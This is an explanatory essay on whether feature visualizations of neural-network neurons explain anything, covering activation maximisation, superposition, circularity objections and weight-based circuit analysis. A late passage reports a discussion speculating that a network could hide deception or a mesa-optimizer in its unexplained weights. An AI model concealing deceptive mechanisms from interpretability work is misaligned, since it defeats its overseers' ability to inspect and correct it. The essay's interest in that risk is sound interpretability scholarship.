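# Is a feature visualization an explanation? Circularity and regress in explaining neural-network features by other features

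## What is a feature visualization, and what does it show about a neuron?

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that shows what kind of input strongly activates a chosen part of an artificial neural network, most often a single neuron. A program makes it by adjusting the pixels of an image in many small steps until the neuron's output is high. The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose how to train a network but not what each of its thousands of neurons will respond to, so researchers have to find that out after training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace today's mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a network's internal computations, partly to feature visualization studies from 2017 onwards and the "Circuits" research programme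 that grew out of them.

In the Circuits work, researchers also used the images to label neurons, and then used the labels to describe how neurons combine. For example, a neuron for wheels and a neuron for car windows feed into a neuron for cars. Critics doubt that this explains anything, and some call it circular.

### Neurons, layers and InceptionV1

A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes the numbers that neurons in the previous layer put out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. With inputs z₁, z₂, … zₙ, weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ and bias b, the neuron's output, or activation, is

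a = max(0, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b).

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy example without a bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is also the activation because it is positive. A second neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0. An earlier neuron excites a later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight. Training sets the weights, but they don't show what the neuron is for.

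Stacking layers of such neurons gives a network. Without the ReLU step, the stack would reduce to one weighted sum of the input, and extra layers would add nothing.

Image networks mostly use convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the whole image, applying the same weights at every position, and produces a map with one activation for each position. Some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and use "neuron" for a single position in it, while others call the whole map a neuron. In writing about image networks, "neuron 55" or "unit 55" usually means the channel.

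Most of the examples in this debate come from one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. It has 22 layers with weights, uses 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters, and applies ReLU after every convolution. Its middle layers have names such as 3b and 4e (often written "mixed3b" and "mixed4e"). Layer 4e has 832 channels, each a map of 14 by 14 positions.

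InceptionV1 is an old network, small enough for a team to examine its roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time. It may also be easier to interpret than most. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on combining interpretability methods, uses this network because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and adds that the reason is still under investigation. Success in labelling InceptionV1's neurons is therefore weak evidence that the same can be done for networks in general.

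### From noise to picture

The idea of drawing the input that most activates a neuron goes back to 2009 work by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. Feucht and Bau recount that, on a network trained to read handwritten digits, the method produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in late layers.

The procedure starts with an image of random noise. The program runs the network on the image and records the chosen neuron's activation. It then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the activation would rise if each pixel value increased slightly, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes this step as x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where x is the image, a is the activation and η is the step size. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Only the image changes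 while the network's weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training. The search finds a local maximum, where no small change to the image would raise the activation, and a different starting image may lead to a different maximum.

Left at that, the method mostly fails. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article that made the technique popular, describe the typical result as a sort of optical illusion for the network: an image full of fine-grained noise that means nothing to a person and yet activates the neuron strongly. The space of possible images is vast, and almost none of it resembles a photograph. So researchers add a penalty for unnatural images. In slightly simpler notation than that of Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, the target becomes

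x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ].

Here x is any candidate image, and a(x) is the chosen neuron's activation on that image (for a whole channel, the average over its map). R(x) is the penalty, or regulariser, which is large when the image looks unnatural. The factor λ, zero or greater, sets how much the penalty counts. "Argmaxₓ" means "the x that makes the bracket as large as possible", so x* is the image that does this, the feature visualization. In practice, x* is the local maximum that the program returns.

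Nobody has a formula for "natural", so R is always a stand-in. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sort the options into three families. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, which removes noise but also suppresses real edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. The third restricts the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. The results look like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts came from the neuron and which from the generative model. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised each of their own images for 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees, in a coordinate system that limits fine detail.

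Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 method fails on larger modern classifiers however many random transformations one adds, because fine detail still fills the image. Any image is a sum of waves, so they fix the strength of each wave at its average over real photographs and let the program adjust only how the waves line up. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces pure maximisation with a different goal. Its program adjusts the image until activations in earlier layers have the same spread of values as they do on real images that activate the neuron.

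The finished picture therefore reflects both the neuron and someone's choice of R. When λ is zero, human taste does not affect the image, but people cannot read it. Experiments are needed to determine how much the readable versions can mislead people.

### Dataset examples

A simpler way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the network on a large collection of real images and pick out those that activate the neuron strongly. These images are called the neuron's dataset examples.

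Real images are varied, but things that occur together in photographs also occur together in dataset examples. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. An optimised image starts from noise, and everything in it is there because it raised the activation (or lowered the penalty). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) concludes that feature visualization "establishes a causal link". That seems right, but the visualization only shows that this pattern makes the neuron fire, not whether other patterns do too.

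Unit 143 in layer 4a shows how the two methods correct each other. Its plain feature visualization looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some of the new images had no eyes, but they all shared a fur texture. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

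Dataset examples can also mislead if we look only at the strongest ones. Most positions in an image produce only small activations, and the images that activate a neuron weakly or moderately may look different from those that activate it most. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, therefore divides the range from zero to the maximum activation into ten equal intervals and samples images from each. A feature visualization can't show how images differ across this range, because it shows only one point at the top.

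### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

One can also visualise any weighted combination of a layer's activations, which researchers call a direction. A direction has an activation just as a neuron does, and this activation can serve as a(x) in the formula above. A feature, in the neutral sense, is a neuron or direction treated as a single unit of analysis, whether or not it has a meaning.

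Many authors define "feature" so that a feature must have a meaning. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must predict the presence of some concept and also influence the network's behaviour in matters related to that concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and lean towards defining a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this is "slightly circular". Using the neutral sense avoids assuming in advance what a picture is supposed to establish.

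A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that ends in a car neuron in layer 4c. Window features excite this neuron in the upper part of its field of view, and wheel features excite it in the lower part.

Such tidy descriptions only fit neurons with one meaning, and many neurons have several. Unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualizations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between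 them stands for 25 possible connections.

The car circuit offers a clue to why training would produce such neurons. The car neuron in layer 4c is fairly pure, but the next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

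A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if each has length 1, reading off one feature while only its neighbour is active gives a false signal of cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The two directions further away give −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. A small negative bias can remove the 0.31 as well, but it also shrinks the true signals. When both neighbours are active together, their false signals add up to 0.62. This seldom happens if features are rare, so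 the network gains more from the extra features than it loses through the errors.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation can also produce them. For example, if one feature is the sum of two neurons' activations and another is their difference, each neuron responds to both features, even though the feature directions are at right angles and there is no superposition. In either case, a visualization of a single neuron may show a mixture of features, and it may be better to visualize a direction. Gorton found candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. A neuron in layer 3b that responded to curves in two very different orientations was split mainly into a feature for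 each orientation, plus a remainder that still responded to both.

### Three questions about a neuron

Someone who studies a neuron may want to know what makes it fire, how the network computes that response from the pixels, or what later layers do with it. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) formalizes part of this distinction with two functions, one from the input to the neuron's activation and another from the activation to the network's final output. Describing each function is a separate problem and may require different methods. Neither function covers how the network produces the neuron's response, since one could know which activation every image produces without knowing the intermediate steps.

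In the formula for x*, the neuron appears only as a(x), its activation as a function of the image. Duplicating an earlier neuron and halving the weights that lead out of each copy changes the network but not this function. The gradient also stays the same, so with the same starting noise and a penalty that depends only on the image, the program returns the same picture. (VITAL is a partial exception, because it compares activations in earlier layers.) The program uses the earlier weights to compute the gradient, but the picture does not reveal them. The layers after the neuron do not appear in the formula, so filling every layer after 4e with random weights would ruin the classifier but would not change the picture of unit 55.

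The method's developers said much the same. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that feature visualization helps show what a network detects, but not how the network assembles these pieces into later decisions or why it makes them. In a blog post of the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that their work of the year before had been "missing something important": how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. They paired the pictures with a second method, which estimates a neuron's effect on an output by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. This let them show that a floppy-ear neuron raised the score for "Labrador retriever", which the picture alone could not have shown. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a network need not use a feature even if words describe it well.

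Olah and colleagues address all three questions for the curve detectors of layer 3b, giving seven arguments that these neurons respond to curves. The four arguments based on feature visualization, dataset examples, artificial drawings of curves and rotated photographs concern what makes the neurons fire. To show how the response arises, they examine the weights. Simpler curve detectors in the previous layer excite each curve detector through positive weights that themselves lie along a curve. To show what the response is for, they examine the next layers, where neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors. As a last check, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and the result behaved much like the original.

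## Why might labelling neurons with pictures be circular?

Three of the seven arguments about curve detectors rest on weights, which are hard to interpret without labels for the neurons they connect. In a curve detector, positive weights arranged in a curve detect curves only if the earlier neuron responds to short lines or curves. If that neuron responded to green dots, the same weights would detect green dots arranged in an arc. The later neuron's label therefore depends on the earlier neuron's label, and a critic can ask what the earlier label depends on.

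The objection comes in three forms: a circle, a regress and a deferral. An answer to one may leave the others standing.

### The circle

1. A weight is only a number. To say what it contributes, we must already know what both neurons mean.
2. A neuron's meaning comes from its weights. Those leading into it determine when it fires, and those leading out of it determine what its firing does. To know what the neuron means, we must already be able to read these weights.

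Reading the weights and understanding the neurons each require the other to be done first, so the neuron labels and the readings of the weights are supported only by each other.

Chris Olah, a proponent and the lead author of *Zoom In*, gives the plainest published statement of both premises in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020 on convolutional networks. Olah imagines a program made up of lines such as "is_wheel = ???" and "is_car = ???", in which the variables have names but no definitions. In a network the weights serve as the definitions, so a reverse engineer has to understand them. But Olah adds that "the weights can only be understood if we understand the neurons". This problem affects every layer except the first, whose weights apply directly to pixels. Olah's solution is to understand all the neurons correctly first, then the weights that connect them.

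The slides contain only the first premise. The second appeared two years later in Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), which compares a network to a compiled computer program. A statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are, yet "the meaning of y and x comes from how they're used" elsewhere in the program. Olah mentions this to explain why variable names are useful, not as an objection. Someone who reverse engineers a compiled program has no such names, so they have to decide which stretches of memory form a variable and then work out what each variable stands for. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its memory. Pictures take the place of the missing names, and *Visualizing Weights*, another article from the Circuits series, calls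 them "automatic variable names for neurons".

How serious the circularity is depends on how we read the word "means". In the first premise, it can stand for what makes a neuron fire, which we can find out by running the network on many images, without interpreting any weights. The second premise is most plausible when "means" also covers how the neuron comes to respond and what later layers do with the response. If researchers can determine what makes a neuron fire from pictures and dataset examples, the explanation need not be circular. If they can't, and they look at the weights to decide, it becomes circular again.

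### Swapping the names

The labels don't affect what the network computes. An invented car neuron, for example, might multiply the activation of a "wheel" unit by 0.8 and that of a "window" unit by 0.6, then add the products and a bias of −0.5. When the wheel unit's activation is 1.0 and the window unit's is 0.5, the car neuron's activation is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6. If we swapped the two names and changed nothing else, the activation would still be 0.6. If we shuffled every label in the network, it would still sort every photograph into the same class.

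An earlier version of this test appears in the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 attack on the AI programs of the day. McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonic" for names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, as Melanie Mitchell recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). A researcher who gives such a name to part of a program is, "until proven innocent", begging the question. McDermott's remedy, quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Truly Part of You*, was to replace the suggestive names with meaningless symbols. For example, one program stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two nodes, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program seems to contain much less knowledge.

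McDermott's programs had little in them apart from the names, whereas InceptionV1 recognises cars whatever we call its neurons. The swap therefore doesn't count against the network or show that its labels are false. Exchanging "heart" and "kidney" throughout an anatomy book wouldn't change anyone's circulation, but it would make the book wrong. Likewise, calling the wheel unit "window" makes a false claim about which images activate it.

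The swap does show that the network's success gives no support to the labels, since the network would be just as successful under any others. We also shouldn't trust a circuit merely because its description sounds plausible. "Windows above, wheels below" sounds right for a car, and the reverse sounds absurd, because of what we know about cars. If a researcher chose the label "wheel" partly because a car neuron ought to receive input from wheel neurons, the researcher produced the good fit by choosing that label.

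### The regress

*Zoom In* contains several chains of detectors. For instance, Olah and colleagues describe a circle detector that the network builds from curves, and a dog-head detector that it builds from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Each description of this kind names more detectors, which leads to another form of the objection:

1. To explain the car neuron, we say that it combines wheel neurons and window neurons.
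2. This explains the car neuron only if we can also explain how the network detects wheels and windows.
3. To explain the wheel neuron we mention arcs, and to explain the arc neuron we mention edges. The same demand comes up each time.

Conclusion: unless the chain reaches something that needs no further explanation of this kind, it explains nothing.

Unlike the circle, the regress runs in one direction. The wheel neuron helps explain the car neuron, but nobody uses the car neuron to explain how the wheel neuron works. The network has a limited number of layers, so the chain must end, and the obvious place is at the pixels. But published circuits usually cover a few layers and stop at units with familiar names. A reader who knows what a wheel is may feel that "wheel neuron" needs no explanation, although detecting wheels in a photograph is a hard problem.

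### Renaming the ability

The third form of the objection needs neither a chain nor a second neuron:

1. We want to know how the network recognises dog heads.
2. The answer is that it has a dog-head feature, meaning a part that becomes active when the image contains a dog head.
3. Becoming active when the image contains a dog head is the very ability we asked about.

Conclusion: the answer moves the ability from the whole network to one of its parts and leaves it unexplained.

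Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, makes this point in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith's example is a language model that recognises Arabic. Saying that it does so "with an Arabic feature" gives some information about how the model stores the result but leaves open how the model computes it. The feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or also to grammar. The label would be the same in both cases, but the second mechanism would be much harder to explain. Smith later judged a related charge of infinite recursion "likely always fatal" to the view that a model understands each concept through a feature for it.

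Neuroscientists met the same difficulty decades earlier. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), David Marr considers the "grandmother cell", an imaginary brain cell that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Marr writes that if we found one, we would know that it exists, but not why, or how the brain could construct it from the outputs of known cells. He also discusses a real case, in which Charles Gross and colleagues reported in 1972 that cells in the temporal cortex seemed to detect hands. Marr thought a real explanation would let us program a detector ourselves, and finding the hand detector "certainly did not allow us to program one".

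By Marr's standard, InceptionV1's curve detectors are better explained than the hand cells. According to Olah's slides, researchers built a version with hand-set weights, using a small Python program to fill them in for hundreds of neurons over five layers. This answers the deferral objection for curves, but the answer lies in those weights, which someone who knew only the label "curve detector" could not have produced.

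Loose use of the word "feature" makes the deferral easy to miss. As *what the hell is a representation anyway* points out, Olah and colleagues mostly use it for something inside the network, as when they write that weights connect features. Elsewhere they use it for something in the image, as in "dog related features, including heads". Because the word has both meanings, "the network detects the dog-head feature because it has a dog-head feature" can seem like an explanation.

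The label is still informative. A network might recognise dogs without any single unit or direction that stands for a dog's head, so finding such a unit shows researchers where the information is and which weights to study next.

### A label is a hypothesis

A neuron's label may be wrong. The dataset examples for unit 409 in layer 4b of InceptionV1 (4b:409) suggest that it detects dog heads. But Olah asks how we know that it isn't a snout detector with a large receptive field (the region of the image that can affect a unit). It might instead respond to a kind of fur found only on dogs' heads. Dogs' heads have both snouts and fur, so all three labels fit the same photographs.

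The feature visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged in an overall structure, which Olah takes to mean "something more like a dog head". That is reasonable evidence, because eyes would not increase the activation of a pure snout detector. Still, the picture shows only what activates the unit most strongly. If a snout alone produced nine-tenths of the maximum activation, "snout detector that also responds weakly to eyes" would be a better label, and the picture might look the same.

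Altered images could separate the three labels:

| Test image | If 4b:409 detects dog heads | If it detects snouts | If it detects head fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole dog's head | Strong response | Strong response | Strong response |
| A snout cut out of its surroundings | Weak response | Strong response | Weak response |
| A patch of fur from the forehead | Weak response | Weak response | Strong response |
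| A head with the parts rearranged | Weak response | Strong response | Strong response |

None of these tests uses the network's weights. They test "dog-head detector" as a hypothesis about which images activate the unit, and it could prove false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) call for such hypotheses in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, where they argue that research on single neurons relies too much on intuition and too little on claims that an experiment could refute. Labels do fail in practice. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an analysis of features in language models, reports numerous features whose automatically written labels don't match what activates them, or what changes when their activation is artificially raised.

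A label that passes the tests in the table can still mislead. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) disputes the hope that a network becomes transparent once we know which node stands for which concept. A node may be active whenever a concept is present without playing the causal role in the network that the concept plays in human reasoning.

### When mutual support is harmless

Beliefs that support one another aren't always viciously circular. Someone deciphering an unknown script may guess that a group of signs spells the name of a town, which gives each sign a provisional sound. Trying those sounds in other inscriptions produces some recognisable words and some nonsense, so the decipherer revises the sounds and reads the inscriptions again. The sounds and the readings justify each other, but a wrong guess soon produces gibberish. The circularity would be vicious if any set of sounds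 gave equally good readings.

Olah's reverse engineer, who has to assign meanings to positions in memory, is in much the same situation, and so is a researcher labelling a network's neurons. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 100 units each, with 10,000 connections between them. The researcher chooses only 200 labels, and all the connections have to make sense under those labels. A wrong label should therefore make many connections hard to explain.

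The constraint is weaker in practice than it looks from these numbers. A person judges whether a connection makes sense, and people are good at inventing reasons. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, even for the curve detectors. Polysemantic neurons weaken the constraint further, because a person can explain away an awkward connection by giving the neuron another meaning. Many units also have no secure label. By Olah's estimate, in 2020 the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", although coverage of the early layers was about 80%.

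Relations between units can also leave more than one choice of labels open. InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways for dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other and later excite the same neurons, which respond to heads facing either way. If we knew only this, we could swap "left" and "right" throughout and the labels would fit equally well. The positions of the weights determine which pathway is which. In units that respond to a head with a neck, the earlier head detector excites the unit only on the side where the head should be, and the sides correspond to the sides of the image. So choosing between the two labellings requires a connection to something outside the labels, in this case the image.

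Some philosophers would object that meaning consists entirely of relations, so mutual dependence is no defect. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a version of this view, called holism, as the picture of word meaning that language models suggest. On this version, two models give a word the same meaning to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. Holism gives little help with neuron labels, however, because "wheel detector" is a claim about wheels in photographs as well as about the unit's place among other units. Grindrod notes a similar worry that relations among words may not connect them to the world.

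*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that researchers don't get a unique set of features when they replace neurons with directions found by a sparse autoencoder. The labels within each of two different sets might support one another well, and their coherence would then be no reason to prefer one set to the other.

Whether the dependence in a given circuit is vicious is therefore partly an empirical question. One way to get evidence is to test the labels without the weights. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, for example, people judge which of two patches in an image changes a unit's activation more when covered. If pictures didn't help people make such predictions, the labels would have to rely on the weights, and the circularity would be hard to avoid. The objection would also be weaker if researchers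 could use the weights alone to find groups of units that work together, before anyone had labelled them. Tracing a unit back to pixels would mainly answer the regress objection.

We can also test a label by changing the network's weights, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Someone who had swapped the labels "left" and "right" would have predicted errors on animals facing left, and testing the network on photographs would have shown that they were wrong. This supports the detector's label but doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce its response.

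## Are the weights the real statement, and the pictures only names?

Researchers in the Circuits programme reply to the charge of circularity by arguing that the explanation lies in the network's weights, and that the pictures only help people keep track of the neurons the weights connect. A badly chosen name makes a statement harder to follow but doesn't change its meaning, so doubts about the pictures would not affect the explanation.

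### A network as a compiled program

*Visualizing Weights*, the 2021 article behind this reply, relies on the comparison between a network and a compiled program. Someone who has only the compiled program can still find out how it works by following the instructions and naming each storage location once they see what it holds. In a network, naming takes almost no work, because software can make a feature visualization for every neuron.

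Olah's 2022 note explains why watching the network's behavior isn't enough. An input image for InceptionV1 consists of 150,528 numbers, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the possible images. The weights are a finite description of how the network responds to all of them.

Weights can also correct a mistake that researchers might make by looking only at activations. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) considers the layer just before a network's dog-head detector, where units respond to snouts, fur and eyes. Together, these features predict a dog's head very well, so a researcher who trains a simple classifier on that layer's activations will find a "dog head" direction, even if the network only combines the parts one layer later. Olah compares circuits to a computer's assembly instructions. Programmers rarely work at that level, but they can use it to check claims made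 at a higher one.

### Reading a car neuron and a curve detector

At position (i, j) of its map, a neuron in a convolutional layer computes the sum

Σ_c Σ_(u,v) W_c(u, v) · z_c(i + u, j + v) + b

and then applies ReLU. Here z_c is the map of activations for channel c in the previous layer, and u and v run over a small grid, from −2 to 2 in a 5×5 convolution. The neuron's weights therefore form a stack of grids, with one grid for each earlier channel.

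*Visualizing Weights* examines a car neuron's weights one grid position at a time. Each position has one weight per channel in the earlier layer. Together, these weights define a direction in that layer, so feature visualization can show what excites the car neuron through that position. The pictures show windows for the upper positions and wheels for the lower ones. Each picture blends everything that excites the neuron through its position, so the method would mislead for a neuron with several meanings.

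Some invented weights show what this arrangement does:

| Earlier channel | Weight at the upper position | Weight at the lower position |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Wheels | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose there is no bias and an upright car produces a window activation of 1 above and a wheel activation of 1 below. The sum is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. If we turn the photograph upside down, the sum is −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6, and the neuron does not activate. We can do this arithmetic without naming the channels, but to predict the neuron's response to the upside-down photograph, we have to know that one channel responds to windows and the other to wheels.

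To study curve detectors, Olah and colleagues fix a pair of channels and look at the 5×5 grid of weights between them. When an early and a later curve detector have the same orientation, the grid has strong positive weights along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The later neuron therefore responds most when the early detector fires at each point along an arc. The weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the orientations match better. The pattern rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

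This regularity makes the labels more credible. If the early units responded to green dots, which have no orientation, the signs would be unlikely to flip between matching and opposing orientations in pair after pair. However, the published grids are not quite the network's own weights. InceptionV1 first passes its channels through a narrow intermediate layer, and the grids show the product of the weights into and out of that layer, ignoring one ReLU.

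### Weights between directions

When features are directions, the network contains no single number that is the weight between two of them. *Zoom In* gives a formula for it:

n₁Wn₂ᵀ

W is the table of weights, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later one. The list n₁ gives each earlier neuron's share in the earlier feature, and n₂ gives each later neuron's share in the later feature. The raised T turns n₂ from a row into a column so that the multiplication works.

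For example, let W have the rows (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), and let the earlier and later features have the directions n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and n₂ = (0.8, 0.6). One unit of the earlier feature changes the sums of the two later neurons by n₁W = (0.38, 0.20). The weight between the two features is the component of this change along n₂, which is 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.20 ≈ 0.42. In a 5×5 convolution, we repeat the calculation for each of the 25 positions. The result describes the sums before ReLU. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it can distort a direction.

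Training fixes W, but a researcher has to choose n₁ and n₂, perhaps with the help of a sparse autoencoder, and a different choice gives different weights between different features. So once features are directions, the full statement has to include that choice as well as the weights.

### What an edit can test

In the circular argument, labels and readings of weights supported only each other. Editing the network adds evidence from its behaviour on real images, which nobody can adjust to suit the labels. Olah and colleagues call circuits falsifiable because researchers can test predictions about such edits.

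Part of such a prediction needs no labels. If we delete a unit, each sum it feeds into loses the unit's activation multiplied by the connecting weight, which follows from arithmetic alone. We need the label to predict which photographs the deletion will affect.

Olah performed a test of this kind when he removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, after which the network misclassified animals facing right. The slides describe the result in one sentence and give no error rate. Deleting almost any useful unit does some damage, so a fuller test would compare these errors with errors on animals facing left and with the effect of deleting an unrelated unit.

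Deletion is also a weak test of the interpretation of the weights, because someone could predict this result from the label alone. A more specific test would flip the unit's input grids from left to right and check whether it now responded to the mirror image. The hand-built curve detectors come closer to this, since their makers had to specify every weight.

Language models provide a better-documented case. These models predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. One model's task was to predict whether a list ended with one closing bracket or two, which depended on whether the list sat inside another list.

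Gao and colleagues traced the weights and found a simple method. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head, a component that combines information from earlier tokens, averages that channel over the preceding text. A second head compares the average with a threshold. With k opening brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to k/n, although the right answer doesn't depend on n.

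This reading of the weights predicts two failures. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment raise k, so the model should close a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list raises n, so the model should use one bracket where it needs two. Both failures occurred, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, whose weights had not been forced to zero. The inputs that tested these predictions had played no part in producing the reading, which counts against the charge that such explanations are merely circular.

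### Many small weights

Published circuits show only the largest weights, because nobody has time to look at them all. *Visualizing Weights* discusses how much the long tail of small weights matters and says "We don't know". Suppose a neuron has one weight of 0.5 and 400 weights of 0.005, and all the inputs are 1. If the small weights all have the same sign, they add up to 2, four times the contribution of the large one. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 0.005 × √400 = 0.1. We can't determine which case applies from the size of each weight alone.

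In a 2020 online discussion of *Zoom In*, one participant raised a version of this worry. They feared that researchers would become very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while missing something important in the other 5%, such as deception or a "mesa-optimizer", a process inside the network that pursues its own goal. Researchers were not close to 95% at the time, since Olah's team did not yet understand most of InceptionV1's neurons.

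One reply proposed writing a new program containing only the algorithms that researchers had found in the 95%, and measuring how much worse it performs. A large drop in performance would suggest that the researchers hadn't understood the network very well. This seems a good check on ordinary behaviour, but an average score could miss a mechanism that acts only on rare inputs.

Another participant doubted that anything as elaborate as deception would end up in the unexplained part by chance. The network would have to hide it actively, so researchers who understood 95% of the network could steer training away from deception before any hiding began. A critic answered that important parts may be hard to understand by default. For example, a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, might implement a simple machine with a few states in a way that is hard to read. Nobody in the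 exchange had measurements to settle the matter.

Later work explains why some weights look meaningless. If the toy network that packs five features into two dimensions as a pentagon only had to copy them, each feature would ideally have a weight of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the others. But the directions overlap, so the formula for weights between directions also gives nonzero weights between different features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these real but useless connections "interference weights". They found that useful and interfering weights can overlap in size, so a researcher can't simply discard the small ones.

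In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a trained language model with one layer and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced part of the layer with a transcoder, which imitates that part using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then calculated all the weights between tokens, positions in the text, features and outputs, about 331 million.

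The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to the output "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Someone who read only the largest weights would mistake it for something the model had learned.

Large weights can also cancel each other. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights in one family of weights come from positions in the text. A second path, through attention, carries position information with the opposite sign, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. The weight from the line-break token itself is small and easy to overlook.

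Part of the tail can be removed with little harm. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of weights that had the least effect on the model's outputs, its loss rose by only about 0.01 nats, meaning it gave the right token about 1% less probability on average. But they had to measure those effects on hundreds of millions of tokens, and choosing weights by size worked far worse. The remaining weights were also hard to read. From a sample, they estimated that tens of millions of weights help the model, many more than its original number of parameters.

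Olah, Turner and Conerly say that whether interference weights can be ignored may be "the pivotal question" for understanding whole networks. They lean towards thinking these weights can be ignored, at least for AI safety, but say they aren't fully convinced, so the worry about the 5% is still open.

### Entangled weights

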